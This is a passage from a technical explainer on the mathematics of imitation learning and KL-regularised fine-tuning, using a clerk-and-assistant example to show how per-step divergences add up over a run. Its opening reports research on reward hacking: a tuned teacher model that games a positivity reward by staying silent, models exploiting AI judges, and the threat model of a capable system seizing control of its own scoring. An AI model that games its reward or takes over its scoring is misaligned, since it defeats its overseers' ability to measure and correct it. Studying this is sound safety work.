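The theorem shows that near-maximal reward is possible with only a small KL divergence. The conclusion that this is dangerous also depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. The paper takes this assumption from earlier work, which argues that a sufficiently capable system could secure the highest reward by seizing control of how people score it. The theorem also concerns a predictor that considers every program, which no real network does. It therefore shows that careful, open-minded prediction does not solve the problem, but it cannot show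 how much room a particular language model leaves for such behaviour.

Replacing KL with TV in the penalty would be worse. TV penalises shifts of probability of the same size equally, whether they go to something the person often does or something the person would never do. A model that maximises reward under a TV limit therefore moves as much probability as the limit permits to the highest-scoring actions, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the person.

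### An experiment with a silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, the same researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a tuned version wrote the teacher's. A smaller model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as reward. The researchers built the teacher so that its total KL from the original Mixtral over each 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

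The best strategy the tuned teachers found was to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its KL budget in the first few turns to establish mutual silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the teacher only partly succeeded with the same strategy.

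GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total KL budget, empty turns became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10, even though the average KL per token had halved. A low KL per token is therefore a poor measure of how far a model has strayed, and the researchers advise developers to monitor the total KL.

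The researchers also doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations would consist of repeated silence in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the tuned teacher is more than 10 nats from people while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral, a gap that is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The one-in-22,000 figure is a guess about human conversation, and the comparison assumes that the tuned teacher falls silent in nearly every conversation. The experiment shows that a modest KL budget can allow a lasting change of behaviour if the new behaviour is simple. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that simple policies generally get the highest reward, which the theorem also requires.

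### What remains of the guarantee after tuning

In 2024, the paper described all leading language models as KL-regularised, but many developers have since weakened or dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training models to reason at length, omits it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports no resulting instability, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. Without a penalty, nothing in the training objective keeps KL(T||Q) small, so a guarantee about the imitator does not carry over to the finished model.

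Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces it with a recent version of the model in training, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate and progress slows. This weakens the safety guarantee because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If the imitator causes some accident once in a billion runs and each stage may move the model by 1 nat, the accident can happen in up to 6% of runs after one stage, 58% after two, and every run after three. A single budget of 3 nats, measured from the original imitator, would have limited it to 17%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failures in this kind of training, advises keeping the original reference fixed for a similar reason.

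A fixed reference and a stronger penalty may still not stop a model from exploiting its judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights, the largest a hundred times the smallest, on a model that learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. According to a better judge, the exploitation was similar at every weight.

Staying close to human behaviour also conflicts with earning reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure a model's forward KL from human language. They prove that further imitation keeps this divergence below a fixed limit, whereas reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer does not, because the reasoning before the answer can take any form. They also prove that for any cap on the divergence, some looser cap allows a higher reward. The theorem does not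 give the size of the gain, which may be negligible for an easy task. The conflict is unavoidable for tasks that people cannot do, since a model that always behaved as people do would also fail.

As a remedy, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring KL from a more cautious imitator, which Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022 to ask the person for help when unsure. This imitator very probably never gives an action more probability than the person does. When this holds, a tuned model within a given KL of the imitator is also within that KL of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator.

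## How differences at each step add up over a run

A 100-step batch has far too many possible records to compare P and Q on each one. It is more practical to compare the two policies at a single step, using the probability that the clerk and the assistant would each take a given action on the same screen. A small difference at every step may stay small over a whole run, or it may grow until P and Q barely overlap. KL divergence, total variation and Hellinger distance each have a different rule for combining the differences across steps.

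### An exact sum for KL divergence

Let π be the clerk's policy and σ the assistant's. P(τ) and Q(τ) contain the same environment probabilities, which cancel in the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ), and the logarithm turns the rest into a sum:

log [P(τ) / Q(τ)] = Σₜ log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / σ(aₜ | hₜ)]

Averaging over the clerk's runs gives the **chain rule** for KL, on which Xu and colleagues build their analysis of log loss:

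KL(P||Q) = Σₜ avg_P KL(π(· | hₜ) || σ(· | hₜ))

Here avg_P is the average over the histories that occur when the clerk does the work. The rule is an equality, so the step-by-step terms add up to exactly the KL of the whole run. For example, suppose the clerk overrides a duplicate warning 20% of the time and the assistant overrides it 50% of the time. The forward KL at that step is 0.19. If the warning appears in 5% of the clerk's runs, it adds 0.05 × 0.19, or about 0.01, to the forward KL of the whole run. Reverse KL follows the same rule with the clerk and the assistant swapped, so it averages over the assistant's histories.

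The chain rule holds whether or not errors are independent, because each term depends on the full history. Suppose again that the clerk never makes a wrong entry and the assistant gets each of 100 entries wrong with probability 0.001. If the assistant's errors are independent, every step adds −log 0.999, and the total is 0.1. If the assistant instead gets either every entry wrong or none, only the first step adds anything, because the clerk's first entry is always correct and the assistant makes no mistakes after a correct first entry. The total is then 0.001.

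One KL is a hundred times the other, although the overall error rate is the same. The chain rule uses the assistant's error rate after histories that the clerk produced, which can be very different from its overall error rate.

### An upper limit for total variation

Total variation has no exact rule of this kind, but the sum over steps is an upper limit. If the clerk works on a batch for the first t steps and then hands over to the assistant, the trajectory law is P when t = 100 and Q when t = 0.

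Moving the handover from after step 60 to after step 59 changes only who acts at step 60. In both cases the clerk produces the history before that step and the assistant does everything after it. The later steps add nothing to the distance, for the same reason that a supplier's later bankruptcy adds nothing. The distance between these two laws is therefore the average TV between the policies at step 60, taken over the clerk's histories. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so adding up all 100 moves gives

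TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ avg_P TV(π(· | hₜ), σ(· | hₜ))

If the assistant starts the batch and the clerk finishes it, the same argument gives a sum over the assistant's histories. Both sums are valid limits, but the one over the clerk's histories is more useful before deployment because the company already has recordings of the clerk.

If the imitator's policy differs from the human's by at most δ at each step, the total variation (TV) distance between their distributions over whole trajectories of H steps is at most Hδ. The actual distance can be close to this bound or far below it, depending on how predictable the clerk being imitated is.

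### An approximate sum for Hellinger distance

Let S be the sum over all steps of the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies, again averaged over the clerk's histories, and let D be the squared Hellinger distance between the laws of the whole run. Then D is at most 7S, and S is at most 2HD, where H is the horizon, or number of steps. The second bound holds because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each step's average is at most 2D.

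Xu and colleagues give the second factor as H, which is too small. Suppose that in 1% of batches the clerk's first action is to open a folder of disputed invoices, and the clerk works there for the other 99 steps. The assistant never opens the folder, and if placed there it would never do what the clerk does. Otherwise the two behave identically. The whole-run distance is only 0.010, because the assistant differs from the clerk only in skipping 1% of the clerk's runs. But S is 1.99, because the 99 steps in the folder add 0.01 × 2 each and the first step adds the remaining 0.01. The ratio is about 199, almost double the horizon of 100.

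This example also shows why the Hellinger sum can be misleading. Once two runs have separated, they cannot become any more different as whole records, but every later disagreement still adds to the sum.

Foster and colleagues list the standard conversion, in which the squared Hellinger distance is at least TV squared and at most 2TV. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 therefore limits TV to 0.1, so the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 between the clerk and the imitator. The limit is tighter for an event B that the clerk never causes. The squared Hellinger distance computed only on whether B happens is never larger than the full one, and one of its two terms is (√Q(B) − √P(B))². If P(B) is zero, then Q(B) is at most the full squared Hellinger distance, which is 1% here.

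### When the clerk is predictable

Engineers have long worried that imitation gets worse after the first mistake, when the assistant reaches screens the recordings barely cover. Measuring its accuracy on the clerk's screens would not detect any such decline.

Foster and colleagues prove, however, that if the clerk always responds to the same history in the same way, the probability that the assistant departs from the clerk at least once is the same in the assistant's runs as in the clerk's.

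This holds because the probability of no departure is the same whether the assistant or the clerk does the work. When the assistant works, a run without a departure contains only the clerk's actions, so the probability of its record is the product of the environment's factors and the assistant's probabilities for those actions. When the clerk works, the clerk's actions are certain, so the probability of the record is the product of the environment's factors alone. The probability that the assistant would have agreed at every step is the product of its probabilities for the clerk's actions. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the same number for each record as when the assistant works, so the totals over all records are equal.

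TV equals the probability that the assistant departs from the clerk's behaviour at least once in a run. Suppose the assistant opens the wrong file at step 12 in 0.5% of runs and follows the clerk exactly in the rest. Then TV is 0.005, whether the assistant recovers at step 13 or gets the remaining 88 steps wrong. Later errors can affect which bad event occurs, but they cannot raise the limit on its probability.

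### Why cost can grow faster than risk

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010, as Foster and colleagues recount, that an imitator's performance shortfall can grow with the square of the length of the run. This is compatible with the result above because the two results concern different quantities.

Suppose the assistant departs from a predictable clerk with probability ε at each step, measured on the clerk's histories. It departs somewhere in the run with probability at most Hε. Suppose also that each wrong step costs £1 and that the assistant never recovers. A departure at the first step then costs £H, a departure at the second costs £(H − 1), and so on down to £1. The average cost is at most

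ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

which grows as H²ε. The table shows both limits for ε = 0.0001.

| Horizon | Chance of any departure, at most | Average cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1% | £0.51 |
| 1,000 steps | 10% | £50 |

Making the run ten times longer multiplies the risk of a departure by ten and the average loss by about a hundred. One factor of ten comes from the extra chances to depart, and the other from the extra steps that a departure can ruin. If the total loss from a run has a fixed ceiling C, the second factor disappears and the average loss is at most C × Hε. The same applies to a single bad event, which either happens in a run or does not.

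Quadratic growth does occur when losses accumulate, and Foster and colleagues note that environments with only three states can produce it. One remedy is DAgger, in which the assistant works during training and the clerk labels the screens it reaches with the correct action, so the assistant can learn to repair its mistakes. If one mistake adds at most μ to the loss when the clerk takes over afterwards, the average loss can grow as μHε instead.

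However, learning to recover does not reduce TV when the clerk is predictable. A run with one wrong click and an immediate correction still differs from the clerk's run, so it counts as much toward TV as a run that empties the account.

### A coin with a slight bias

The disagreement identity fails when the clerk acts partly at random. The sums for KL and TV still hold, but they can give very different results.

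Suppose two suppliers sell the same part at the same price, and the clerk flips a fair coin to choose between them for each order. The assistant chooses the first supplier 51% of the time. At each step the TV is 0.01 and the forward KL is 0.0002. The table shows what happens as the number of orders grows.

| Orders | Sum of step TVs | Forward KL | Pinsker's limit on TV | Actual TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
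| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | above 1 | 0.998 |

TV cannot exceed 1, so the sum of step TVs is a useless bound in every row. The KL bound is much tighter, giving 0.32 for a run of 1,000 orders, where the true distance is about 0.25.

The sum is so far off because it effectively compares the two runs one order at a time. If the clerk and the assistant use the same random draw at each step, they disagree on 1% of orders, so almost every run of 1,000 contains at least one disagreement. But a judge who sees one complete record has to work out which policy produced it, and the clerk's own randomness makes that hard. The assistant gives the first supplier an average of 10 extra orders in 1,000, while the clerk's total typically varies by about 16 from run to run.

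The extra orders grow in proportion to H and the random variation only in proportion to √H, so a bias that nobody would notice in one order becomes noticeable over a long enough run. In 100,000 orders there are 1,000 extra, against a typical variation of 158. The clerk gives the first supplier more than 50,500 orders in about 0.08% of such runs, and the assistant does so in about 99.92%.

The same TV at each step adds up to a larger difference over a run when the clerk is predictable. If the clerk always chooses the first supplier and the assistant does so 99% of the time, the TV at each step is still 0.01, but the KL is about fifty times larger than for the coin, and the TV over 1,000 orders is 0.99996.

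Neither distance depends on the direction of the bias. If the assistant favoured the first supplier on odd-numbered orders and the second on even-numbered ones, KL and TV would be the same as in the table, though neither supplier would gain overall and a different event would reveal the bias. A distance between trajectory laws therefore reflects a systematic error but doesn't show that it is systematic.

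A check of individual steps can also miss a correlated bias. Suppose the assistant favours the first supplier throughout half of its runs and the second throughout the other half, by 51% to 49% each time. Averaged over many runs, it chooses each supplier exactly half the time on any given order. Yet the TV is about 0.09 over 1,000 orders and close to 1 over 100,000. The chain rule captures this difference because it conditions each choice on the history, and an assistant that has chosen the first supplier more often so far is slightly more likely to choose it again.

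### Whether real errors cluster

The mathematics allows errors to follow any pattern, so experiments are needed to learn how they behave in real systems. The available studies of long tasks count wrong answers, which are not the same as departures from human behaviour. If a clerk pays the wrong supplier in 2% of runs, a perfect copy of the clerk does too and has a TV of zero from the clerk, while an assistant that never makes the error has a TV of at least 0.02. Error rates from these studies therefore cannot directly replace the step distances in the formulas above, but they can show whether one error makes the next more likely.

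*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. Each language model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

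If accuracy were the same at every turn and errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy would have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy would have the same chance of getting through 693. But accuracy fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored only whether the model had added the latest number correctly, so accuracy did not fall simply because one wrong total made every later total wrong.

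To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was always the same length, so only the errors in it could explain a difference. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. As the fraction of errors rose, accuracy fell, even in these large models. The researchers call this **self-conditioning** and also report it in more realistic tests, including web shopping.

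Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue its context in the most likely way, and a list full of mistakes most likely continues with more mistakes. On this account, self-conditioning may itself result from faithful imitation. A model that has learned how people's documents continue should predict more mistakes after a careless page, even if the user wanted correct sums.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without such reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. The experiment is good evidence that one error can cause others, but the strength of this effect depends on the model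 and its context.

### The same mistake in separate copies

Errors can also be correlated when no copy sees another's mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves.

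They used a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini for each move. Each call contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so a long history of errors could not build up. For each move, they collected answers until one led every other by three votes. They discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

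Voting works best if separate attempts at a move fail independently. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of about one in a thousand, independent attempts would both fail on an average of only 0.01 of the 10,000 moves. Even if correlation made double failures ten times as common, the test would probably have found none.

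If errors were independent, we would expect the first two answers to both be wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves in the full run. The number was much higher when the researchers included overlong answers, especially if they also repaired badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them. Rejecting both kinds of answer reduced these shared failures, but one move, number 10,241, still needed 18 votes.

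The two published wrong answers for that move have the same cause. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. Both times, it read one list from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, and illegally placed disk 13 on that peg. The answers differed only in how the model wrote down the resulting position.

This correlation is between attempts at the same step, and we can't infer from it whether errors cluster along a run. It does matter when several assistants check one another by voting, because if a wrong answer is the most common one, adding votes makes it more likely to be chosen.

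### Errors at a few important steps

Some steps may matter far more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the common argument that long outputs must fail because every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. They propose two error rates, a higher one for k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a much lower one for the other n − k:

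P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each token in a 1,000-token output has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of no error is 0.004%. If only 90 key tokens can be wrong, each at the same 1% rate, the chance of no error is 40%.

Most of this improvement comes from a lower average error rate, and hardly any from its uneven spread. The average in the second case is 0.09%, and 1,000 independent tokens with that rate would also be error-free about 40% of the time. Long outputs stay reliable only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length, or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, but this doesn't establish the hypothesis, because if the share stayed at 9%, the chance of an error-free output would still decay exponentially, only more slowly.

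Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that errors cluster because a wrong key token commits the model to a false claim, which later tokens then support. This is plausible and resembles self-conditioning, but their formula leaves it out, multiplying the probabilities as if the errors were independent. They describe their model as a synthesis of other research and acknowledge that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark. Their model is a hypothesis about where errors occur and does not measure how strongly they cluster.

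### Correlation can make whole runs more successful

Clustered errors do not necessarily make long tasks harder to complete, but *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) concludes that they do, based on 23,392 attempts by ten models at 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The average success rate fell from 76% for tasks that would take a person up to five minutes to 52% for tasks of two hours or more. The paper argues that success falls faster than independent errors would predict because errors are positively correlated.

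A simple example contradicts the theoretical part of this argument. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and the average error rate is 1% per step. If the errors are independent, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of runs succeed. Now suppose that half the runs have an error rate of 2% per step and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but errors are now positively correlated, because an error at one step means that the run has the 2% rate at every other step. All the runs with a zero error rate succeed and so do 13% of the others, so 57% succeed overall.

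Khanal and colleagues derive a formula that would allow at most 22% of runs to succeed in the 57% case. They correctly show that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of errors, but wrongly infer that fewer runs have no errors. With the average number of errors fixed, greater variance here means that more runs have many errors and more have none. For two steps, each with error rate ε, the chance that both succeed is exactly (1 − ε)² plus the covariance between their errors, so a positive covariance always raises that chance.

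Their data do not clearly show a faster decline either. They treat long tasks as having about four times as many steps as short ones, so a model that completes 76% of short tasks should complete 0.76⁴, or about 33%, of long ones. They point out that Qwen3 30B completed only 22%. But eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% of long tasks against a predicted 74%. The comparison is crude, because longer tasks may also be harder at each step.

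Khanal and colleagues' argument could be right for tasks that let an agent correct its mistakes, as real tasks often do. They suggest that a confused agent tends to stay confused. If so, it will repair fewer of its errors and complete fewer tasks. But the prediction of (1 − ε)ᵀ for T steps with independent errors holds only if every error is fatal, so it is the wrong comparison for such tasks. When an error is fatal, what the agent does afterwards cannot change whether the run succeeds.

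Correlated errors are not safer just because they raise the success rate. In the 100-step example, the correlation raises the share of perfect runs from 37% to 57%, but it also raises the chance of ten or more errors in one run from about one in 13 million to one in 58,000.

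## Why the distance may have a floor above zero

If the clerk's policy lies outside the model class, more recordings can bring the assistant only so close to it. The smallest distance that any policy in the class can reach is a floor:

floor = min over policies σ in the model class of d(P, Q_σ)

Here Q_σ is the distribution over trajectories when the actions come from σ, and d is TV, KL or squared Hellinger distance. Rohatgi and colleagues call the squared Hellinger version irreducible error, because no algorithm that picks a policy from the class can achieve a smaller distance. The distance achieved can be larger, since training does not always find the closest policy.

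If the TV distance has a floor of 0.3, the event inequality cannot give a limit below P(B) + 0.3. Some event's probability does differ by at least 0.3, but that event may be harmless, such as which of two windows the assistant opens first. Whether a floor is dangerous therefore depends on what causes it.

### Missing memory

Suppose a supplier has two accounts in the ledger, numbered 0 and 1. At the start of each batch, the clerk picks one at random and posts all ten of the supplier's invoices to it. Either account works, but the books won't balance if the clerk splits a batch between them.

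An imitator with no memory has no record of which account it used last. If it flips a fair coin for each invoice, it matches the clerk's frequencies on every individual invoice, because both use account 0 half the time. But the clerk produces only two sequences, ten 0s or ten 1s, each with probability ½. The imitator produces all 1,024 possible sequences equally often, so it splits 99.8% of batches between the two accounts, which the clerk never does.

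TV is therefore 0.998, and the forward KL is log(½ ÷ 1/1,024), or 6.2. By the chain rule, the KL is a sum over steps, and the first step adds nothing. Each of the other nine adds log 2, or 0.69, because the clerk's choice is certain given the history and the imitator gives it a probability of only ½. Both values are large in this example because the imitator's actions are independent while the clerk's are correlated.

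| Memoryless imitator | TV | Forward KL | Split batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin for each invoice | 0.998 | 6.2 | 99.8% |
| Always uses account 0 | 0.5 | infinite | none |

No memoryless imitator has a forward KL below 6.2 or a TV noticeably below 0.5. Different policies reach these two floors. The coin flip has the lower log loss but is much the worse of the two for the company.

If the imitator could see its previous entry, the floor would be zero, since it could flip a coin once and then repeat the result. Other habits need a longer memory. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues describe people steering a robot around an obstacle. Both sides are equally good, and each person commits to one. An imitator that forgets its choice may swing between the two and hit the obstacle.

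### Missing information

A machine has a warning light that comes on 10% of the time, and its operator presses the stop button exactly when the light is on. The imitator is trained on the operator's actions, but its camera does not show the light, so it learns to press stop at random 10% of the time.

If the company logs only the button, the two laws are identical and every distance between them is zero. The laws differ once the log also includes the light.

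| Light | Button | Operator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Stop | 10% | 1% |
| On | No stop | 0% | 9% |
| Off | Stop | 0% | 9% |
| Off | No stop | 90% | 81% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, or 0.18. The probability of the dangerous event, "light on, no stop", rises from 0 to 9%. If the light comes on independently at each of 100 steps, the imitator fails to stop for it at least once in 99.99% of runs, even though its log of button presses still matches the human's perfectly.

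An imitator that never pressed stop would be closer to the operator, at a TV distance of 0.10, the lowest any imitator can reach without seeing the light. It would also be slightly more dangerous, because it would ignore the light every time it came on.

A distance measured on a log covers only the events it records. Extending the guarantee to later consequences does not solve this, because the extension relies on the same record leading to the same consequences whoever did the work. That is false when the log omits the light. When the log shows "no stop", the light is never on if the operator was in charge, but it is on in 10% of cases if the imitator was.

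A company can easily make this mistake when it trains an assistant on screen recordings of a clerk. The recordings leave out a colleague's remark that a supplier looks suspicious, or a letter on the desk. The clerk's refusals to pay then look random, and the assistant learns to refuse at random. Comparing more screen recordings won't reveal the problem, because they all lack the missing fact. The company has to find out what the clerk was responding to, for example by asking.

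### Missing computing power

An imitator may also have all the information it needs and be unable to use it. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of documents that read "The prime factors of m are p × q", where p and q are large random primes and m is their product. Such a sentence is easy to write by picking two primes, multiplying them and putting the product first. But a language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce m first and then factor it.

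A perfect policy for this exists as a mathematical rule, because m determines p and q, but it is hard to compute. Cao and Vempala assume that no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large enough random primes more than 1% of the time, which is a version of the common cryptographic assumption that factoring is hard. Under this assumption, every efficient next-token model has a TV of at least 0.99 from the real documents once the numbers are long enough. A closer model would factor m more than 1% of the time when given the sentence up to "are" and left to finish it.

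A model that chooses m as the real documents do will get at least 99% of these sentences wrong. It could avoid errors by writing only numbers it can factor, but such numbers are rare in the real documents, so its TV would still be close to 1. The paper's main theorem is more favourable to next-token training, but it concerns tests of limited size on short stretches of text.

People often write things in a different order from how others read them. A teacher may choose the answer to an exercise before writing the question, but a student sees the question first. If the training documents also included the writer's working, with the two primes at the beginning, the model would only have to choose primes and multiply them, and this floor would disappear.

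A network that is too small has a similar floor. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a weak model trained to copy a stronger one.

### Continuous actions

A clerk chooses among a limited number of keys, but a driver can turn a steering wheel by any angle. Suppose that on one bend the driver always turns it by exactly 10 degrees and the imitator always turns it by 10.001 degrees, a difference no passenger could feel. The event "the angle is exactly 10 degrees" has probability 1 for the driver and 0 for the imitator, so TV is 1 and KL is infinite in both directions.

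More data does not always reduce the distance. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider an expert whose action depends on one number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. With n examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n, because the action cannot change much between neighbouring examples. But in the worst case, the learner almost never predicts it exactly. This can happen even if the model class includes the expert's policy, because a finite number of examples does not single it out.

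Such an imitator departs from the expert at the first step of almost every run, so TV is close to 1 and guarantees almost nothing. Real drivers are less exact than this expert, because tremor spreads their steering over a range of angles. An imitator that reproduced the tremor could have a TV below 1, but one that steered without any tremor would have a TV of 1.

### How small errors grow

If we measure the error in degrees or millimetres instead, it can be small at each step and still grow large over the run. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in favourable conditions, where the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system is **stable** both with the expert in control and with nobody in control. Stable means that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially.

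They construct a family of tasks in which a learner can achieve a small average error ε on the expert's own runs. On at least one of these tasks, the extra cost when the imitator takes over is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces a smooth, memoryless policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. A second theorem shows that the large costs do not occur only in rare runs.

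The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. For example, a robot arm might have to move along a line. When the arm is off the line by x, the expert or imitator controlling it applies a correction of a × x. In one numerical case, each step multiplies the error by 1.2 + a in the first system and by −0.95 + a in the second. The first system's expert uses a = −1.2 and the second's uses a = 0.95, so each expert would remove an error in its own system in one step.

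But neither expert ever leaves the line, so the recordings contain no evidence about the value of a. If the imitator uses the first expert's correction in the second system, the error more than doubles at every step. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in both systems. At that rate, an error of 0.1 millimetres becomes 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

If nobody controlled the first system, it would return to the line, because a second variable pushes the arm back. In the demonstrations, the expert cancels that push, so a faithful imitator cancels it too. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate the expert.

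This proof fails without the restrictions on the policy. Suppose the imitator can compute the size of the right correction but not its sign. A policy with a memory or a clock can try one sign and then the other, and one of the two removes the error. A policy without memory can choose the sign at random at each step. If the uncorrected error would grow by 5% a step, the right sign removes it and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.1. After ten steps, the error remains in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it is about 1,700 times its original size. The average error still grows by 5% a step, but it is concentrated in ever fewer runs. A policy that is not smooth can instead switch sign according to the size of the error.

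Ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid exponential growth in error if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough around the usual path to show how the expert corrects errors. But if the system is unstable when nobody controls it, then for some tasks no policy learned from the expert's runs alone avoids exponential growth, even if the policy uses memory or randomness.

These are worst cases, and typical robots may behave better. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult stable system, the imitator performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random movements did better than every learned policy. Among the learned policies, those that committed to several actions at a time did well.

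Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that committing to long enough sequences of actions limits an imitator's error whenever the system is stable with nobody in control. The squared error over the whole run is then at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's runs, however long the run is. The imitator has to carry out each sequence without adjusting it, because reacting frequently to its own errors makes them grow.

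For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues randomly disturb the expert's movements during some runs and record the action the expert intended. The training data then include recoveries from small errors. But the disturbances also shift the expert's average path, so an imitator that perfectly fits disturbed runs alone may still be wrong. They therefore keep some undisturbed runs as well.

### Rounding, noise and tolerance

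These results limit the average size of errors, whereas the event inequality limited the probability of every event. Several methods recover a similar limit on event probabilities for continuous actions.

One option is to round the actions. If the company records steering angles to the nearest degree, 10 and 10.001 become the same action, and log loss works as it does for keystrokes. But the imitator then carries out rounded actions instead of the exact ones. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that, in the worst case, the total loss over a run is at least proportional to H times the sum of the rounding error and the error from limited data. More recordings reduce only the second error, so the rounding error remains as a floor.

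The method of rounding matters too. Evenly spaced bins limit the error everywhere, while a scheme learned from data may be accurate only on the expert's runs. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which a learned scheme has a tiny average rounding error on those runs, yet an imitator that uses it loses a fixed amount at every step.

Another way to reduce the distance is to add noise. Suppose the imitator's steering is off by 0.01 degrees at each of 100 steps. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree to both the driver's and the imitator's steering lowers the TV over the run from 1 to 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the TV is 0.38. However, the guarantee is now relative to a driver whose steering is noisy. If 1 degree of noise makes that driver hit the kerb in 3% of runs, the limit for the imitator is 7% (3% plus the TV of 0.04), even if the real driver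 never hits it.

A **transport distance** instead allows for small differences. It keeps the definition of TV by coupling, but ignores differences up to a tolerance ε:

W_ε(P, Q) = min over couplings of the probability that the two runs ever differ by more than ε

With ε = 0, this is TV. If the imitator's run is in B and the human's paired run is within ε of it, then the human's run is in B or within ε of it. Writing B_ε for this larger event gives

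Q(B) ≤ P(B_ε) + W_ε(P, Q)

The imitator's accident rate is therefore at most the human's combined rate of accidents and near misses, plus W_ε. Suppose a person moving a robot arm never hits a shelf but passes within 1 centimetre of it in 5% of runs. If W_ε is 0.01 for a tolerance of 1 centimetre, the imitator hits the shelf in at most 6% of runs.

This protects less against systematic error than TV does. An arm that is always 5 millimetres too far to the left has a W_ε of zero at this tolerance, but it hits the shelf on its left whenever the person would have cleared the shelf by less than 5 millimetres. These collisions are limited only by how often people leave so little room.

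Block and colleagues combine noise with a transport distance. They add noise to the imitator's observations both in training and in use. The imitator then gives each action almost the same probability in two almost identical situations, so a small displacement rarely changes what it does. It also outputs simple feedback controllers instead of raw movements, and these pull the robot back towards the planned path. On a simulated quadrotor, an imitator trained this way on one demonstration did better than one trained on raw commands from ten demonstrations.

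Their guarantee has a price in accuracy. Leaving out constants that depend on the system, the limit on the probability of a difference larger than ε is

Hε + E/ε²

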